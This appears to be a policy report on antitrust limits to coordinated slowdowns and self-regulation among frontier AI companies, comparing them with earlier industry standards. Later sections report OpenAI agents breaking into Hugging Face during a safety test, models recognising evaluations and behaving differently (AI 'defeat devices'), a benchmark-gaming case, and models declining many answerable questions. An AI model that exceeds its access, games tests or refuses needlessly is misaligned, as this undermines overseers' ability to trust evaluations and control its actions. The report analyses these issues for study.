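Congress has reduced the antitrust risk for rivals that do research together. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, extended to joint production in 1993, requires courts to judge research ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, anyone who later wins a suit against them can recover only actual damages, plus interest and costs, instead of the usual triple damages. A venture that caused $10 million of harm would owe about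 that much instead of $30 million.

The Act does not cover an agreement that stops members from doing their own other research, unless the restriction is reasonably necessary to protect secrets they have shared. Frontier companies could therefore develop tests for dangerous capabilities together under the Act, but an agreement to halt their own training runs would fall outside it.

In 2004 Congress gave similar protection to standards bodies that are open, balance different interests, work by consensus and allow appeals. The protection covers the body but not the companies that take part, and an earlier case shows why. In 1980 makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of a widely used safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, and they won the vote. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian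 Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that their campaign did not count as protected lobbying of government, although many states and cities routinely turned the code into law. Companies can lawfully ask a government for a rule together, but the protection for lobbying does not cover manipulating a private body's vote.

### Felstead on a joint pause

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) is the most careful application of this law to an AI slowdown. Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, supports giving companies a lawful way to pause. He mainly worries that a court would see a joint pause as an output restriction, an agreement by competitors to produce less, which courts ordinarily condemn *per se*.

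Felstead tests this on a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Evaluators would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it, and the other developers, once notified, would pause work on similar models. They would resume after dealing with the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each company decides for itself to pause, under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge. A formal contract to pause carries the most legal risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

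| Arrangement | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One company pauses by its own decision | Section 1 does not apply, because there is no agreement |
| Companies develop safety tests together | Rule of reason, with limited damages if they notify the government |
| A standards body writes tests that companies may adopt | Rule of reason for the body; the companies have no special protection |
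| Companies sign separately with one auditor who can trigger pauses | Unsettled, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
| Companies promise one another to pause | Serious risk of being illegal *per se* |
| A statute requires companies to pause | Little antitrust risk, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A pause that rivals can trust needs firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for anyone who cheats. Felstead points out that each of these would also help an antitrust plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments had none of them, and the scientists involved were not selling competing products.

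A court might not apply the *per se* rule. Felstead quotes a warning about output limits from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football. The Supreme Court used the rule of reason in that case, because sports teams need some common rules to have a product at all, but still struck the limits down. AI companies could not rely on the same reasoning, since each can build a model without the others. Felstead's better argument for them is that the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not customers of any of the companies. A judge might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that only a failed test can trigger. Finding out would still take years of litigation, and the companies would face the threat of treble damages and of suits by state attorneys general, whom a friendly federal government could not restrain. Felstead thinks this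 prospect deters companies even from cooperation that would survive in court.

Felstead wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to say when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry about replacing them. New guidelines would help, but would not bind courts or private plaintiffs. He thinks a statute requiring developers to stop at defined thresholds would be the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near term.

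### Buist v. Anthropic

The first test came less than three months later, on 18 September 2026, when four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Six days earlier, Dario Amodei had called for the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed.

The plaintiffs bring a single claim under section 1, which the government also used in the smog case. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, sets out their theory that the companies publicly made an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the proposal and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They also cite a July statement by executives of three of the companies about the pressure not to slow down alone, and an alleged working group that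 had met since then. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had also confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs rely entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They may not need to, since sincerity did not help the engineers in 1978.

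The subscription price has not risen, so the plaintiffs claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge". For example, if a subscriber pays $20 a month for a service that competition would have made worth $30 by next spring, and the slowdown leaves it worth only $25, she is $5 a month worse off. The plaintiffs want treble damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

Both halves of the case have weaknesses. Praising an essay is not necessarily a promise to do anything, and companies can work together on safety without agreeing to release weaker products. The plaintiffs also concede that the alleged agreement is too recent to have affected any product on sale. They argue that it has already changed the companies' incentives for what to invest in and release, which will be hard to show without internal documents. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could demand those documents, which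 may worry the companies more than the damages.

By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had answered, and no judge had ruled on any of the allegations or certified a class. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court scheduled a first case conference for 23 December 2026.

### The request for an exemption

Amodei had foreseen the problem, and in his September essay he asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. According to Stan, the plaintiffs cite both remarks, treating the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent.

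Congress has granted narrow antitrust exemptions before, such as a 2015 law that protected companies sharing information about cyber threats with one another. But in September the political prospects for another were poor. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, as saying "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking for one. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to profit-making companies deciding through private agreements how to keep AI safe.

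Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call Amodei's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They favour structuring safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. The history of the car industry gives their suspicion some support. The carmakers in the smog case also had a public purpose and official encouragement, and the government came to believe that they had used both to delay pollution controls. Existing law leaves room for joint research and open standards, so companies that only want to compare safety tests need an exemption less than Amodei's request suggests.

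A waiver that covered only conversations would not be enough for companies that wanted to pause together, because the agreement to pause is the part most likely to be illegal. Felstead supports a legal route to a pause but opposes any general exemption for AI companies, and wants conditions strict enough to prevent ordinary collusion. An American exemption would not bind the European Commission, which could still investigate a pause that affected customers in the EU. Since 2021, the Commission has had a precedent for treating a limit on technical development as a cartel.

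## Coordination among frontier AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, four frontier AI companies have signed promises to test their own models, publish safety policies and hire auditors. None of them has signed a promise to slow down because a rival does, although subscribers who sued in September 2026 allege that the four have agreed to slow down.

### 2023 to 2025

The Frontier Model Forum, founded in July 2023, is the oldest of the joint efforts. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders the following year. It funds safety research and publishes guidance on testing. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about security flaws, threats and worrying model capabilities. The Forum has no power to inspect or penalise its members.

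In 2023, 15 American companies also made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to have insiders and outsiders test their systems before release. Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Five of the six companies that signed an accord with President Trump in 2026 were among the original 15.

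In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. Each promised to decide what level of risk it would regard as intolerable, to publish a policy for staying below that level, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. The policies were due by the next summit, in February 2025. By the end of 2025 about a dozen of the 20 signatories had published one, and Elon Musk's xAI had met the deadline only with a draft. The signatories that published nothing faced no penalty. Each AI company wrote its own test, whereas the carmakers that promised automatic brakes in 2016 all had to pass the same one.

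Under most of the policies, the company picks a few dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and tests its new models for them. If a model reaches the threshold, the company may release it only with stronger safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests and better protection against theft. Because each company sets its own thresholds, it can also change them. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short, arguing that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if the others carried on. Both companies were leaving themselves room to respond to competition, and a common standard is supposed to solve that problem.

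The policies now have some legal force. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Under the law, companies still largely decide what their policies contain.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. In OpenAI's test of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and got more wrong. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests. Each company let a direct competitor publish unflattering findings about products it was selling, which is more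 than the carmakers of the 1960s did. But the tests covered models already on the market, so neither company risked having to delay a release.

### Hassabis's proposal

By mid-2026 the US government had begun to intervene in individual models. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI agreed to limit its next model to customers the government had vetted.

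On 14 July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published an essay proposing a permanent standards body. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes the body as modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms at their expense and under government supervision. Companies would at first volunteer their models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, all models, including foreign ones, would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Hassabis wanted it running by the end of the year.

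Others had already proposed a supervised body of this kind. Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate, did so in April, and Google did so in a policy paper in June, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Hassabis's proposal attracted far more support. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who endorsed it. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA.

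That version stalled. According to 李 (2026), *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, the White House had drafted an executive order. After Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to settle on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

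In the same month, senior people at the frontier companies signed a joint statement on the pace of automated AI research. They asked for international coordination but did not commit to slowing anything down themselves.

### Twelve September and after

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". During a safety test, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code.

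On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for frontier AI development to be paced. By Berkowitz's timing, Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis agreed at 7 p.m. but added that the details still needed work. Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter but had stayed out of the industry's own calls for a slowdown. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

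The only definite promise to come from Amodei's plan was Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, whether or not anyone else did the same. According to Huamani and Chan, Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. The rest of the plan required agreement, and Amodei hoped that the leading companies, with help from democratic governments, would adopt common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress.

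He also described possible agreements with China and other authoritarian governments. The easiest would be to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Countries could also agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest step would be to limit how fast AI systems build improved versions of themselves. Amodei compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. He accepted that without such a deal, American companies could slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese companies allowed.

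On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to launch it without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the body's tentative name in its title and notes that her publication had not verified the report.

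As 李 summarises the plan, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would:

- support testing by third parties before a model's release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The US government already has a testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but some members of the group thought it lacked the resources. Its leadership had also been unstable. Kahn reports that its director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

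The group had also discussed possible leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, the founder of the evaluation group METR, was on a list of possible scientific advisers. Some of these people had not yet been formally approached. By early December the three companies had not announced a launch.

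### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns xAI), together with OpenAI's president, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Trump at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls" on their models, give their oversight staff enough authority, hire an independent outside auditor to judge whether the controls worked, and have a board committee review the reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the text allows that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". None of these steps concerns the pace of development, although Amodei's call for a slower pace had helped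 bring the companies to the White House.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him telling reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". The agreed steps don't provide for that. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's own board. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism and notes a New York Times report from the same day that OpenAI had failed to act on staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The promise to give oversight staff more authority therefore addresses a real weakness, but it will be the hardest of the four for outsiders to verify.

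A government task force oversees the accord. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December it met the six companies and announced the first dates (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
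| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether it is keeping the accord |

According to the White House statement reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish their work, or on a common test like the one in the carmakers' braking pledge. In January an outsider will be able to tell whether Meta has hired an auditor, but not whether Meta's controls are effective.

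By early December 2026, the various efforts had reached very different stages.

| Effort | Status | Who checks | Cost of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies signed, and about a dozen published policies | No official checker | No penalty |
| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised this publicly | The evaluators | No penalty |
| A slower pace | Leaders of four companies have endorsed the idea, with no agreed terms | Nobody | No penalty |
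| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The press has reported a plan, and OpenAI has confirmed joint work on a standards body | Perhaps auditors the authority would certify | Undecided |
| White House accord | Six companies signed, and their first deadlines fall on 31 December | An auditor each company hires | No penalty |

### What FINRA has that the planned body would lack

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning it makes and enforces rules for an industry under a government regulator. Its power comes from compulsory membership. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong, so a firm that FINRA expels has to leave the business. Members fund FINRA through fees based on their size and activity. Its examiners inspect each firm every few years, and more often if the firm looks risky. They can demand records and testimony, and a broker who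 refuses can lose the right to work in the industry.

If FINRA examiners find a firm overcharging its customers, the firm usually settles and pays a fine, and FINRA may suspend the people responsible. If the firm disputes the finding, it gets a hearing and can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC also has to approve FINRA's rules and can rewrite them. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

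The Standards Authority, as the press has described it, would share FINRA's technical role and perhaps its funding model. Membership would be voluntary, so a company that disliked a ruling could leave and keep selling its models. The authority would have no legal right to see a company's records. Nobody has described any fines. No equivalent of the SEC would oversee it, although the three companies originally wanted federal oversight.

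The lack of a supervisor would affect the rules as well as their enforcement. Thomas argues that an unsupervised industry body's best strategy is to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. In his design, the supervisor could order the body to write a rule by a deadline, and would write the rule itself if the body's response was inadequate. The companies would rather do the drafting, so they would have a reason to keep writing rules. He also expects members to want enforcement, because every rule costs some companies more than others and each will want its rivals examined. Members might still want enforcement without a supervisor, but the Standards Authority would have little power to provide it.

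FINRA has many critics despite its powers. Kahn cites Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint that it favours the firms that pay for it. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, has said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but a consulting firm that advises on securities lawsuits found that FINRA had labelled none in the first year, although at least 13 appeared to qualify. A voluntary body is unlikely to be stricter than FINRA, which has compulsory membership and a federal supervisor.

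Thomas thinks a statute is essential because it would make membership compulsory, give the rules legal force and let rivals discuss safety without breaking antitrust law. Until Congress acts, he suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government shield some cooperation between companies from antitrust liability. Federal agencies could then limit their AI purchases to companies that met standards CAISI had approved. This would give the body some leverage, since the government is a large customer.

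### What an auditor would check

The accord requires each company to hire an auditor within weeks. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against standards that accountants have developed over many decades, but no comparable standards exist for frontier AI. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) point out that models outgrow the tests, testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can go out of date when the developer changes the model. They recommend certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of a particular model on a particular day. Tabassi was formerly the chief AI adviser at the US government's standards institute.

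Some of the missing criteria may come from the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found. Appia is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains that Appia will turn international standards, which tend to be general, into specific criteria that a third party can use to check a model, a data centre or an application. For example, if a hospital buys software that one company built on another company's model, the hospital could reuse the evidence from an earlier check on the model. OpenAI hopes this would also let countries accept one another's assessments. Appia writes specifications and does not regulate anyone. It would help auditors most if its criteria covered the dangers of frontier models as well as ordinary faults.

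OpenAI has also published guidance on what an outside evaluation should disclose: the exact system tested, the tools it could use, how the testers tried to bring out its abilities, the resources they had, and how they checked the results. These details matter because a tester who gives a model no tools and only an hour to work can easily conclude that it is harmless.

OpenAI takes part in the International Organization for Standardization's AI committee, an AI consortium led by the US standards institute, a coalition on labelling the origin of images and video, and the Internet Engineering Task Force. Most of this work concerns interoperability or security, where companies have their own reasons to cooperate and a strong record of doing so. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it four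 months later, and Google followed within weeks. In December 2025 Anthropic transferred it to a new foundation that OpenAI had helped to set up under the Linux Foundation. Frontier companies can evidently agree on a standard within months when following it helps all of them sell more.

### Objections to the companies' plans

On 13 September, a day after Amodei's essay, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody disputes the need for guardrails, only "who writes them, who gets to participate". Cohere signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, so Gomez does not oppose safety promises in general. He does have a commercial interest, since smaller companies find compliance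 costs harder to absorb.

Supporters of a FINRA-style body have some answers to Gomez. Hassabis wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board, with seats for open-source developers. Thomas would extend membership to any company maintaining a model that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, which only a handful of models now do. Startups would then have a vote, and he thinks the cost of taking part would be small next to what they already spend on computing. He would have the government set the threshold, because established companies have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. According to 李, however, the planned Standards Authority would itself set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round, which would spare them the tests but could also leave them without a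 say in the rules. This leaves the reported plan open to Gomez's charge on this point, unlike Hassabis's original proposal.

Sacks suspected a different motive. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, the whole thing was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies they govern. Altman had already said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law, and on 23 September he told the United Nations Security Council that the company would slow down. The pledge rebuts Sacks's charge only if OpenAI slows down more than it would have anyway, and outsiders have no agreed way to measure that.

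Other critics accept the danger but doubt that companies can police themselves. Stan reports that Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who later worked for Meta, also criticised the idea at a conference in Amsterdam. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made a more limited criticism of Hassabis's proposal in July. He understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules, but wanted independent audits of compliance and a precise timetable for making the rules compulsory.

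The history of the American electricity grid gives some support for starting with voluntary standards. Power companies chose to follow an industry body's reliability standards from the late 1960s. In 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and two years later Congress made the standards compulsory under a federal regulator. The industry had its rules ready by then. But the voluntary period had lasted more than three decades and ended only after a disaster, and Bengio's timetable would be meant to avoid both.

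Nguyen and colleagues are most concerned about funding. They compare an AI evaluator paid by developers to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the bonds they rated and misjudged many of them before the 2008 financial crisis. They want neutral funders to pay for writing the standards and companies to pay for shared testing equipment. Crash ratings from the IIHS avoid the conflict in a similar way, because insurers, not carmakers, fund the institute. Nguyen and colleagues also propose a multiyear agreement that would tie each company's funding to access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either. Under the accord, by contrast, each company picks its auditor and presumably pays for the audit.

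In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the Joint Commitment in many ways a positive step, though he thinks it leaves questions open. Trump defended self-policing by saying that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. Thomas also argues that the companies know more than any agency could, but he concludes that they should write the rules under a government supervisor.

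Trump and Huang had earlier rejected the reason for coordinating. In September Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and Huang said that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science" and that the predictions were irresponsible. Nvidia sells the chips other companies use to train their models, so a slowdown would cost it sales, but Huang is right that nobody can calculate the probability of such a catastrophe. The biologists at Asilomar wrote rules even though they could not calculate the probability of the catastrophe they feared. Huang's objection also doesn't apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, which had already happened. Two weeks later both men signed an accord that commits the companies to controls against that kind of intrusion.

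## How frontier AI differs from the earlier cases

This table compares frontier AI with six earlier efforts on the six common questions. The last row describes the White House accord of September 2026.

| Case | Who took part | What they agreed | Who checked | Cost of falling short | Time taken | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3, at the IETF | Engineers from rival companies, most of which gained from one protocol | A design for encrypted connections | Everyone else's software | Failed connections | 4 years | Yes, most popular websites adopted it |
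| Do Not Track, at the W3C | Browser makers, privacy advocates, and advertisers who stood to lose data | A signal, but not what sites had to do about it | Nobody | None | 7 years | No |
| Asilomar | Biologists, who delayed their own work | A pause, then containment to match the risk | Funders and universities | Loss of grants | 2 years | People mostly complied, but the danger never appeared |
| Federal crash standards | Carmakers, because the law required it | Minimum results in crash tests | The maker, with government spot checks | Fines and recalls | 5 months for the first, 28 years for airbags | Yes, though the number of lives saved is uncertain |
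| Automatic brakes | 20 carmakers, at modest cost | Deadlines for brakes that passed a simple test | Anyone who read the yearly public reports | Bad publicity | 6 months to agree, nearly 11 years to finish | Companies complied, but the test was weak |
| Diesel exhaust | Three German car groups, which saved themselves trouble | A limit on the use of cleaning fluid | The companies themselves | None, until the EU fined them | 5 years in force | It held, and the public breathed dirtier air |
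| Frontier AI | Six American companies, which could lose ground to others | Internal controls and an outside auditor | An auditor that each company hires | None | First deadlines 3 months after signing | Too early to tell |

Each entry in the AI row has some precedent. Do Not Track had no penalty either, and carmakers also certify their own cars. People who call AI a special case usually point instead to its speed, the uncertainty about its dangers, models that can recognise when they are being tested, the money at stake, and competition with China.

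### Speed

Anthropic published four versions of its strongest model between April and November 2026, about ten weeks apart on average. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, is dated 7 April. The *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out on 9 June, and versions 5.1 and 5.2 were out by 11 November. OpenAI may be able to go faster. According to the forum post *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, GPT-6.1 already existed while outsiders were still examining GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI could train the newer model largely within a week.

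Standards take much longer. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) reports that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) takes 18 to 36 months to develop one.

| Effort | Time to reach a final text | New models in that time, at one every ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Carmakers' braking pledge | 6 months | 3 |
| Carmakers' agreement on SUVs | 10 months | 4 |
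| An ISO standard | 18 to 36 months | 8 to 16 |
| NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA | 23 months | 10 |
| W3C patent policy | 3½ years | 18 |
| TLS 1.3 | 4 years 4 months | 23 |
| Federal rule on passive restraints | 15 years | 78 |

The carmakers agreed on automatic brakes in six months, partly because the IIHS was already testing them. The W3C's patent policy took years because companies disagreed about money, and the passive restraint rule took years because successive governments kept reversing one another's decisions. Frontier companies that have already written their own tests might agree on a common one in months if none of them had much to lose.

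Companies can also carry out an agreement faster when the product is software. Carmakers needed nearly 11 years to put the brakes in every class of vehicle they had promised, because they had to redesign cars and wait for old models to go out of production. An AI company can change the model that all its customers use in a day. TLS 1.3 also spread within months of its publication.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that AI governance has to work at "software speed" and that arms-control treaties may be too slow a model. AI changes faster than the technologies in the earlier cases, by enough that rules specifying a test in detail stop working. The W3C's colour-contrast formula has been in use since 2008 and still works tolerably well, but a test that separates dangerous AI models from harmless ones this winter could be useless by next summer.

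### Uncertain danger

The biologists at Asilomar could only guess at the probability of an accident, but they agreed on which experiments were more dangerous than others.

Experts on frontier AI disagree about the reasons for their risk estimates as well as the size of the risk. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. The evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October and also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, a reason that will stop applying as the models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling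 out misalignment".

Other outsiders have declined to give a verdict or have interpreted the same evidence in the opposite way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one frontier model for misalignment because the model remarked too often that it was in a test. OpenAI sees some of GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour as good news, but the forum post on the model treats it as a possible warning sign.

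Uncertainty about misalignment differs in kind from the uncertainty at Asilomar in 1975, because an AI model that behaves well in a test may be safe or may have recognised the test. A weakened bacterium that died quickly outside the laboratory would have raised no such doubt. Misuse is closer to the Asilomar case, because testers can usually rank models by how much they help an amateur build a weapon or break into a computer. Some of the danger from AI is also less speculative than the danger considered at Asilomar, since AI agents have already broken into other companies' systems.

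### Products that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emission controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Regulators call such software a defeat device.

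Official tests ran the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds that the software could recognise. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, asked West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on the road instead. According to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, the contract was worth about $69,000 and the cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

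The team carried portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove five routes in California, through cities, along highways and up and down hills. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on the hills. But on the rollers in a California government laboratory, both Volkswagens passed, at about 0.02 grams per kilometre against a limit of about 0.043. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the Passat averaged six times the limit. It met the limit on flat stretches at a steady speed, so a short drive on that kind of road could have missed the problem.

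Thompson and colleagues acknowledged that three cars proved little about diesel cars in general, but the gap between laboratory and road emissions needed an explanation. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* records that the regulators demanded one and that Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 to a second engine setting meant only for certification tests. A week after its first formal notice, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of separate settlements over the cars. ICCT (2014) had already gathered data from 97 trips in 15 diesel cars, while European officials were working to add road tests to their approval rules.

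Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, applies the term to AI. His definition has three parts: something in the input tells the model whether it is in a test, the model's behaviour changes accordingly without anyone declaring it, and the change improves the test result. If *S* is the average score on the test's own criterion, the last condition is

*S*(test) − *S*(use) ≥ Δ, with Δ > 0.

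The definition does not mention intent, so it covers both mechanisms that engineers built and ones that emerged in training. Ferrara classes 11 of the 30 cases he gathered as engineered and 19 as emergent, but his sample is too small and selective to show which kind is more common. In one engineered case, from April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 model in a public ranking, where it briefly came second, and then released a different version to the public.

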